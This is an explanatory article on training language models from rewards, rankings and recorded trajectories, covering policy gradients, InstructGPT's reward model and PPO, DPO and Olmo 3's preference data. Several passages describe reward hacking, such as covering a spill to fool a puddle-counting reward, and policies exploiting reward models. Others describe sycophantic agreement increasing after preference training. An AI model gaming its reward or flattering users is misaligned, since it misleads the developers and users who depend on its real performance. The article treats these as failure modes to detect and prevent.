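# Fine-tuning language models on rewards, rankings and other interaction feedback

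## What interaction feedback is and how a language model can learn from it

Interaction feedback is any signal about the result of a language model's own output or action. For example, a person ranks four answers to the same question, a game returns a score, a program passes or fails its tests, or a user deletes a sentence the model just suggested. Developers can use these signals to train the model further, so that outputs like the successful ones become more probable. The mathematics comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that collect reward, although a fair amount of what is called reinforcement learning is ordinary supervised learning on well-chosen data.

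Language models need interaction feedback because pretraining does not provide it. In pretraining, developers show a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, fairly well. That text is full of other people's successes and failures, but it contains nothing about what happened after this model produced an output, because the model has not yet produced any. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of the result. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with pretraining only, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, followed by Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of web-page metadata. This is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain but a poor answer, and the pretraining objective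 does not distinguish between the two.

This gap matters more when a language model directs a robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the SayCan robot system, points out that language models get no information about how their output affects any physical process. Given the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one. This criticism fits a freshly pretrained model better than the models people use now. Lambert describes three kinds of training that developers apply after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs; training on human preferences; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. The last two use interaction feedback.

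### One spilled drink

One example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose a language model chooses the actions of a kitchen robot, and somebody has just spilled a drink.

The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For example, it might start with "find a sponge" three times in four and with "find a vacuum cleaner" otherwise. The *reward* is a number for how good the result was, such as 1 if a sponge reaches the person who asked and 0 if not. Ahn and colleagues scored individual robot skills this way. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and two of them had to agree that it had succeeded. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and rewards in order: puddle in view, find the sponge, 0; sponge in view, pick it up, 0; sponge in hand, bring it over, 1. When the model generates an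 attempt during training, practitioners call it a *rollout*.

A *value function* estimates expected future reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual versions. The state value V is the expected total reward if the policy continues from a given situation, and the action value Q is the same quantity with the first action fixed. A discount factor often makes later rewards count for less. Suppose attempts that open with the sponge succeed 80% of the time and those that open with the vacuum cleaner never do. Then Q is 0.8 for the sponge and 0 for the vacuum cleaner. If the policy chooses the sponge 75% of the time and the vacuum cleaner 25%, V is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than expected, Q minus V, so it is +0.2 for the sponge and −0.6 for the vacuum cleaner.

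Because the reward here is 1 or 0 and undiscounted, the value of an action is its probability of success. SayCan relies on this fact, and uses the word *affordance* for the estimated probability that a robot skill will succeed from the current state.

Training data for the kitchen robot can be on-policy or offline. *On-policy data* come from the current version of the model, so the robot tries the spill again after each change to the weights. *Offline training* uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories, such as last month's logs or a human operator's, and allows no new attempts. The difference matters most for actions missing from the recordings. If nobody in the logs reached for a paper towel, offline training has no evidence about using one, whereas an on-policy robot will eventually try it.

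The *KL penalty* guards against a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a camera program sets the reward by counting visible puddles. Dropping a tea towel over the spill would then score as well as wiping it up. A policy that learns to drop the towel is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want. To discourage such shifts, developers keep a *reference model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. For a single output y to a prompt x, the deduction is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is a number the developer sets. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it also slows changes the developer wanted.

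### The basic update

For a model that answers questions, the robot's sequence of steps shrinks to one: a prompt arrives, the model produces a whole response, and the response earns a reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard rule for this case, the policy gradient:

∇J = average over sampled outputs of [ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b(x)

J is the expected reward, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. R is the reward the response earned, and the baseline b is the reward expected for this prompt. Their difference, A = R − b, is the advantage. After the model samples a response, the update shifts the weights to raise the response's log-probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeded the baseline. If the reward was lower than expected, A is negative and the same step lowers the response's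 probability.

The logarithm makes a change in the expected reward possible to estimate. That change is a sum, over all possible outputs, of each reward times the change in that output's probability, and there are too many outputs to enumerate. But the change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the sum can be rewritten as an average over outputs sampled from the model, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. The method also doesn't need a formula for the kitchen. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it works by running the policy and observing rewards, without differentiating through the environment. The same book calls the original algorithm, Williams's REINFORCE of 1992, "reward-weighted maximum likelihood". The description is apt because the rule becomes supervised fine-tuning when A is 1 for every example and the examples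 come from a file.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the plain version of the method uses a single number to push every token's probability in the same direction. If a 300-token answer goes wrong only in its last line, the method pushes down the sound opening as much as the mistake. These errors average out only over many samples, in which sound openings also appear in successful answers. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many attempts.

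### Two answers, worked through

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, each with a probability of 50%. Answer A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0.

The network outputs logits, raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. With two answers, only the difference d between the logits matters, and the probability of A is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). At the start, d = 0, so p = 0.5. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so its gradient is the slope of p with respect to d. That slope is p(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, from the softmax derivative, which *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) writes out for a full vocabulary. An exact gradient step of size 1 moves d from 0 to 0.25 and raises the probability of A to about 56%.

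(The figure depends on what one treats as adjustable. If the step moves the two logits separately, one goes up by 0.25 and the other down by 0.25, the difference grows by 0.5, and A reaches about 62%.)

In practice the gradient has to be estimated from samples, and a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Without one, a sample of A gives a step of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sample of B gives 0. The average is right, but each step is either twice the exact gradient or zero. With a baseline of 0.5, the expected reward, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A sample of B has an advantage of −0.5, and since raising d lowers the probability of B, its step is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 as well. Both samples now give the exact gradient. Real problems are never this simple, but a baseline that does not depend on the chosen output still leaves the average step unchanged and reduces the noise.

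Repeating the exact step takes A past 90% after thirteen rounds, with smaller and smaller gains because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. It also shrinks as p approaches 0, where the effect is more serious. If the good answer starts at 1%, one step raises it to about 1.01%, while a supervised step of the same size on a demonstration of that answer raises it to about 2.6%. In a similar toy problem, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this difference to REINFORCE scaling each answer's update by its probability, which maximum likelihood does not do. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning and use reinforcement learning afterwards. Lambert likewise holds that training on human feedback needs a strong starting point.

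Adding a KL penalty to the example, with the original 50/50 model as the reference, changes where training ends. The first step is unchanged because the trained model still matches the reference. After that, the penalty pulls back harder as d grows, and training settles at d = 1/β. With β = 0.5, the probability of the better answer stops at about 88%. With β = 0.1, it goes above 99.9%, so the penalty hardly matters.

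The toy example adjusts the logits directly, whereas a real model computes them from weights shared across all prompts. A training step that favours one answer to one question therefore also slightly shifts answers that nobody scored.

### Two places to put what interaction teaches

One way to use feedback is to change the model's weights. In their survey of related work, Ahn and colleagues describe an approach that "finetunes language models with interactive data" and cite three papers from early 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned people's rankings of answers into a reward and trained a model called InstructGPT to increase it. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained language models on recorded trajectories from video games and simulated robots, with each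 step labelled with its return, the reward still to come. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) used expert demonstrations in a simulated household. Where they had no demonstrations, they used the agent's own attempts and relabelled each failure with whatever goal the agent had reached.

Of the three papers grouped under "finetuning with interactive data", only InstructGPT trains a model to maximise a reward. The main methods of Reid and colleagues and of Li and colleagues use supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The model learns to reproduce actions from a set of trajectories, and information about outcomes enters through the labels, so there is no advantage to compute. In the recordings that Reid and colleagues used, other controllers had taken the actions, so the models learned from the consequences of those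 controllers' actions rather than their own.

Ahn and colleagues contrast all three with their own approach, SayCan, which needs no further training of the language model. SayCan multiplies the model's probability for each robot skill by a value function's estimate that the skill will succeed, then picks the skill with the highest product. This is *runtime steering*, which changes the output the system chooses without changing the language model's weights. Feedback still plays a part, because Ahn and colleagues used reinforcement learning on successes and failures to train the value functions, which are separate from the language model. At the end of their paper, they ask how robotic experience might improve the language model itself.

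The distinction has remained in use since the systems of 2022. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reinforcement fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, from methods that work only through the text the model receives. They argue for changing the weights because a model may need to adapt more deeply to an environment and remember what it learned there.

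### What a practitioner has to do

1. Choose a signal, and ask what could score well on it without being good. Passing tests show that a program passes those tests. Rankings record what particular people preferred when they compared particular answers.

2. Collect it. The main question is whether fresh attempts are affordable. A program can run its tests again for very little, while a robot in a real kitchen needs time, supervision and somebody to spill the next drink, and that pushes a project towards recorded data.

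3. Train. If the model almost never produces a good output, start from demonstrations. If it sometimes does, a reward has something to work on.

4. Check behaviour, including behaviour that the signal never touched, since every update changes shared weights.

5. Look for exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a policy may drift from its starting model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, the model that predicts human ratings, instead of improving. A rising reward curve looks the same in both cases. Nor can one assume that a KL penalty is in place: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it, and names the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams.

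6. Decide whether runtime steering would serve better, preferably before paying for the training. It needs a set of candidate outputs to choose from and a trustworthy estimate of how each would turn out. SayCan had both, in the form of a fixed list of robot skills and a value function for them. Someone who wants better essays from a chatbot has no such list, and would have to generate the candidates first and find a way to score them.

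## Training on human rankings

A program that scores essays is hard to write, but a person who reads two essays can usually say which is better. Training on human rankings turns many such judgments into a reward. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for current practice with InstructGPT, which they built from GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. They took the method from earlier work on summarising text and applied it to whatever customers asked for. Developers have since replaced several parts of the procedure, and InstructGPT illustrates what each part was for.

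### Demonstrations, rankings and unlabelled prompts

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and replying to delicate prompts, and chose mainly people whose labels matched the researchers' own and who wrote good replies. Most of the training prompts were ones OpenAI's customers had typed into a web page for trying out earlier versions of the model. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, and over 96% of the data was in English. The training had three steps.

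1. Contractors wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them.

2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers that the models had produced. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict these rankings. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable in training.

3. For about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to raise the score. This step used 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

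The third step involves little interaction, because each episode is a single response. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The customer who wrote the prompt never sees the answer or asks a follow-up question. The reinforcement learning is on-policy, since the current model writes the answers, but the human judgments behind the reward are mostly about answers from earlier, supervised models. Developers can make the judgments more current by collecting new rankings of the latest model's answers and repeating the last two steps. Ouyang and colleagues collected a minority of their comparisons this way.

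### From a ranking to a score

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Nobody tells it what that number should be. The training data only contain pairs in which a labeller preferred one answer, y_w, to another, y_l. For a prompt with K ranked answers, the loss is

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) · Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

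The sum runs over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first answer. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model predicts this preference with a probability of σ(1) = 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability. This is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in the three cases, so comparisons that the model gets wrong change it most.

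Ranking several answers at once uses a contractor's time efficiently, since four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But these comparisons are not independent, because each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, since it could update on the same answer up to eight times. They therefore put all comparisons from one prompt into a single batch element. Each prompt then contributes to only one update, and the model processes each answer once, so nine answers need 9 passes through the network instead of 36. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting more than a prompt with four.

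The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

Disagreement among the contractors limits how accurate such a model can be. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had merely learned individual tastes, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were in the training data and slightly lower, 69.6%, for the others. The highest possible accuracy may be well above these figures. If each contractor departs from a common view independently and at the same rate, 73% agreement between two contractors implies that each agrees with the common view about 84% of the time, so a reward model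 that had learned that view perfectly would also score about 84%. This estimate doesn't apply if the contractors disagree because they want different things, since there would then be no common view to learn.

### PPO and its clipped update

The basic policy gradient uses each batch of attempts for one update. Attempts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch, but after the first step the data come from an older version of the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps of this kind often change the policy so much that they ruin it. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each action, which in a language model is a token, it computes the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the current policy and its probability when the data were collected.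 It then maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage, clip confines ρ to the given range, and ε is typically 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 10% and turned out well, with an advantage of +1, raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 12%, where ρ = 1.2. Beyond that, the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 8%.

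The minimum is needed in the opposite situation, when updates for other tokens have pushed the probability of the good token down to, say, 7%. The clipped term is then a constant 0.8, so it provides no gradient to correct the drop. The minimum is the unclipped term, 0.7, whose gradient can raise the probability again.

Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. The same objective with neither scored −0.39, mainly because it did very badly on one task. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so these scores do not carry over to language models. Clipping also had fewer chances to take effect in InstructGPT. The researchers collected 512 answers at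 a time, divided them into eight minibatches and went through them once. Every ratio is exactly 1 in the first minibatch, so clipping can only affect the other seven.

PPO also gives each token its own advantage, whereas the plain policy gradient uses one number for the whole answer. In InstructGPT, a second network acts as a value function. It starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to estimate, after each token, how much reward is still to come. A token that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage, even if the answer later goes wrong. Using a value function means training another large network and keeping it in memory.

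### The full objective

The complete quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised has three terms:

average over sampled answers of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · average over pretraining text of [ log π(text) ]

π is the policy being trained, and π_SFT is the supervised model from the first step, used as the reference model. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

The first term is the score from the reward model. The second is the KL penalty, which here keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model learned to score (the section on exploiting the reward explains what can happen otherwise). With β at 0.02, the penalty is mild. An answer that has become 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model loses only 0.2 points. Over 200 tokens, a change of that size requires each token to become just 5% more probable. Human ratings were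 highest with β between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

The third term is ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on standard language tests. Strengthening the KL penalty did not restore the scores, even with a β of 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, and it reduced the reward considerably. This is probably because the penalty only covers answers to the customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts never use. Pretraining text covers a much wider range. Adding the third term doubled the training time, because the researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer.

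### What InstructGPT gained and lost

In the main evaluation, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

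These comparisons somewhat favour InstructGPT because people had written the prompts for models that follow instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Contractors who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

The comparison with the supervised model shows the effect of the rankings better than the comparison with GPT-3, because both InstructGPT and the supervised model were trained on the demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time against the supervised model, so the rankings added a lot to what the demonstrations had achieved. The source of the demonstrations mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned two other copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from one of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the same supervised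 model, these copies won only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively.

This training took far less computation than pretraining. The supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at 10^15 operations per second) and the final InstructGPT model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Results on more specific measures were uneven. In tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

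Some faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned this preference. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

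Ouyang and colleagues' results for their 175-billion-parameter models show how much scores fell on standard tests and how much of the drop pretraining text reversed. In the tests below, the prompt included a few solved examples, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
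| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The repair is complete for SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and partial for the other two benchmarks. It appears less effective when the prompt contains no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model scored 15.2. The supervised model had already dropped to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

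### Training without a reward model

InstructGPT's procedure involves four networks during reinforcement learning: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model or a value function. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the same KL-penalised objective, without the pretraining term. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

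π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. No one can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are too many answers. (Some methods for steering a model at runtime start from the same formula and approximate it.) Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

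r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The reward-model loss only needs the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the policy in training for π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

This is the earlier reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model as the score. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the scores differ by 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, the predicted preference is 53% and the loss is 0.63. As in the reward model, pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues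 found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO needs only stored pairs of ranked responses and two networks, and the model generates nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did as well as PPO or better in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO trains offline, so the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it starts to produce more often, whereas in PPO new answers are scored throughout training. The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected answer loses probability faster. The probability that both lose goes to answers outside the data, which nobody has judged.

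### Comparisons that no person made

Developers have also replaced the labeller. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and comes with the data for every stage of training, so readers can see in detail how a more recent recipe uses preferences. The stages follow the familiar order of supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning, but the amounts of data and the sources of judgment have changed a great deal. The table compares InstructGPT with Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without writing out its reasoning. Two of the Olmo counts come from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which reused the data.

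| Stage | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 prompts | 2,152,112 examples |
| Preferences | about 33,000 prompts, with rankings by contractors | 259,922 pairs, with models supplying answers and preferences |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 prompts, with scores from a reward model | 171,950 prompts, with scores from programs and an AI judge |

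*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the makeup of the preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, the developers took one answer from Qwen3-32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred without judging the individual answers. Another 10,000 pairs concern conversations with several turns. A GPT model judged the answers in most of the remaining pairs. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in the DPO stage.

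Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, with poor ones from a weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, to train Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. Further supervised training on the Qwen3-32B answers alone made Olmo 3 Think worse, but training on the pairs with DPO, using 200,000 prompts, made it better. Their explanation is that the difference between two answers can teach a model something even when the better answer is no longer good enough to imitate.

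It is unclear how far this extends. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a single strong–weak pair of models underperformed in its experiments with small models, even with prompts from a dataset designed for the model being trained. A model trained on one fixed pair can learn whatever distinguishes the two models, including stylistic habits unrelated to quality.

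The choice of preference data has modest effects on test scores at small scale. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model with DPO on several public datasets and on its own selections of 170,000 to 190,000 pairs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 38.1 before this training, between 38.4 and 43.6 after training on the existing datasets, and 44.3 with the best selection. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all scores fell within about two points of each other. More data is not always better. Ettinger and colleagues often got better models by stopping early, so they treat dataset size as a setting to tune. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed their procedure and used 150,000 pairs.

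DPO also takes relatively little compute. *WildTrace* (2026) reproduced it for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs and one pass through the data, using 32 pairs per batch and a learning rate of one millionth. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 18 hours on a full search over learning rates, with 64 GPUs per run. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days.

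That last stage also uses an AI judge. For ordinary chat prompts, Qwen3-32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. It scores answers to about 50,000 of the 171,950 prompts for Instruct and 21,000 of the 104,869 for Think. Programs check answers to the rest, which are mathematics, code and instructions with precise constraints. The algorithm keeps PPO's clipping but has no value function or KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues say that leaving out the penalty did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation. Since programs checked most of the answers, this is weak evidence about rewards that come from rankings or judges alone.

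A language model used as a judge needs written instructions. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which people wrote only a rubric, a description of what counts as a good answer, and a language model made all the comparisons. Writing a rubric is far cheaper than paying for 33,000 rankings, and a developer can revise it in an afternoon. But how the model applies the rubric depends on its training, so the developer still needs some human judgments to check its comparisons against.

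### Finer labels

A ranking shows that one answer is better, but not where or why. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty parts of long answers and name the type of error. They then trained three reward models. The first scores each clause for relevance, repetition and coherence, the second scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. During PPO, the model receives each score at the end of the passage it covers. For example, a false first sentence gets a negative factual reward and a true second sentence gets a positive one, whereas a ranking-based reward is a single number given after the last word.

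Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators agreed more often about the errors than about overall preferences, though they rarely marked exactly the same words. In both human and automatic evaluations, the model trained on error labels made fewer errors of every type than one trained on preferences.

A second experiment isolates the effect of timing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ almost only in when the model is rewarded. The average worst-case toxicity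 score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. However, sentence rewards require running the classifier after every sentence. All of these experiments used models with under a billion parameters, and in a larger system a good value function might recover some of the same information.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not aligned their model with human values in general. Several groups' preferences shaped it. Contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings, while the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Customers determined which prompts the model saw. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees'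 networks. The researchers stated that they were not claiming any of these groups was "the right source of preferences".

Nineteen contractors answered a demographic survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The test with new contractors does little to answer the concern, because they came from the same two suppliers.

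During training, labellers followed instructions to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. This visibly affected the model, which usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed the order of priorities.

When people disagree about which answer is better, training on their rankings turns the majority's preference into something close to a rule. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. The reward model fits this best with a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85 / β). With β at 0.02, the odds become e^42 to 1, so the model would virtually always answer A. Only a β of 1 would reproduce the 70/30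 split. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, so the data could not show which prompts people disagreed about.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a text affects, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They also think that no single system can satisfy everyone. Wu and colleagues later took a small step towards adjustable models by changing the weights on their three reward models, which let them make answers more complete or more concise for different users. This adjusts the style of an answer but does not resolve moral and political disagreement.

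The preferences in Olmo 3's data come largely from AI judges, Qwen and GPT models that other companies trained on feedback from people the Olmo developers did not choose. A developer who uses such a judge can publish the preference pairs, as the Allen Institute did, but cannot survey the people whose feedback trained the judge.

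## Training on recorded trajectories

DPO works offline, on stored pairs of single answers. Developers can also train offline on recorded attempts that take many steps, such as robot logs, games or long conversations. This makes sense when recordings exist and new attempts are expensive or dangerous. Dialogue is a typical case. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) argue that live reinforcement learning quickly becomes impractical when each attempt takes several exchanges with a person, while large quantities of past conversations already exist.

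The simplest way to use recordings is behaviour cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning on every recorded action. A model trained this way copies the mistakes in the log along with the successes. Filtered fine-tuning keeps only the best trajectories, so the model sees fewer mistakes, but it has less data and learns nothing from the discarded attempts. Most of the methods below try to use the whole log.

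### Asking for a high return

Suppose a recorded attempt has three steps, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The return-to-go at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, so here it is 3, then 2, then 2. Return-conditioned training writes these numbers into the trajectory, before each state s and action a:

3, s₁, a₁, 2, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃, a₃

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. If the actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. To use the model, a developer gives it a high target return, say 3, and the first state, and the model predicts an action. If that action earns a reward of 1, the developer subtracts it from the target and gives the model a target of 2 at the next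 step.

Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as the Decision Transformer. The model can learn from bad attempts because their low labels train it to associate their actions with low returns. But the labels do not distinguish skill from luck, so if a reckless action happened to precede a high return in the log, asking for a high return makes the model more likely to repeat it. Asking for a return that no recorded attempt achieved is also risky, because the model had no examples of it to learn from.

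### Language models on games and simulated robots

The Decision Transformer starts from random weights, but Reid and colleagues started from two models that had already learned to predict text. One was the smallest GPT-2, which has 84 million parameters by their count. They pretrained the other, ChibiT, on Wikipedia articles. It had about 600,000 parameters, the same as the original Decision Transformer. Because the recordings contained no language, new input layers turned each return, state and action into a vector of the size the model expects for a word.

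Reid and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

loss = action error + λ₁ · similarity loss + λ₂ · language loss

The similarity loss pulls each new input vector towards the closest word vector, so the inputs look more like the text the model was trained on. The language loss continues ordinary next-word prediction alongside the new task. The weights on these two losses, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps. Neither loss mattered much. On data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ChibiT scored 82.1 with both, 80.9 without the similarity loss and 81.4 without the language loss, and the score with both had a spread of 4.6 between runs.

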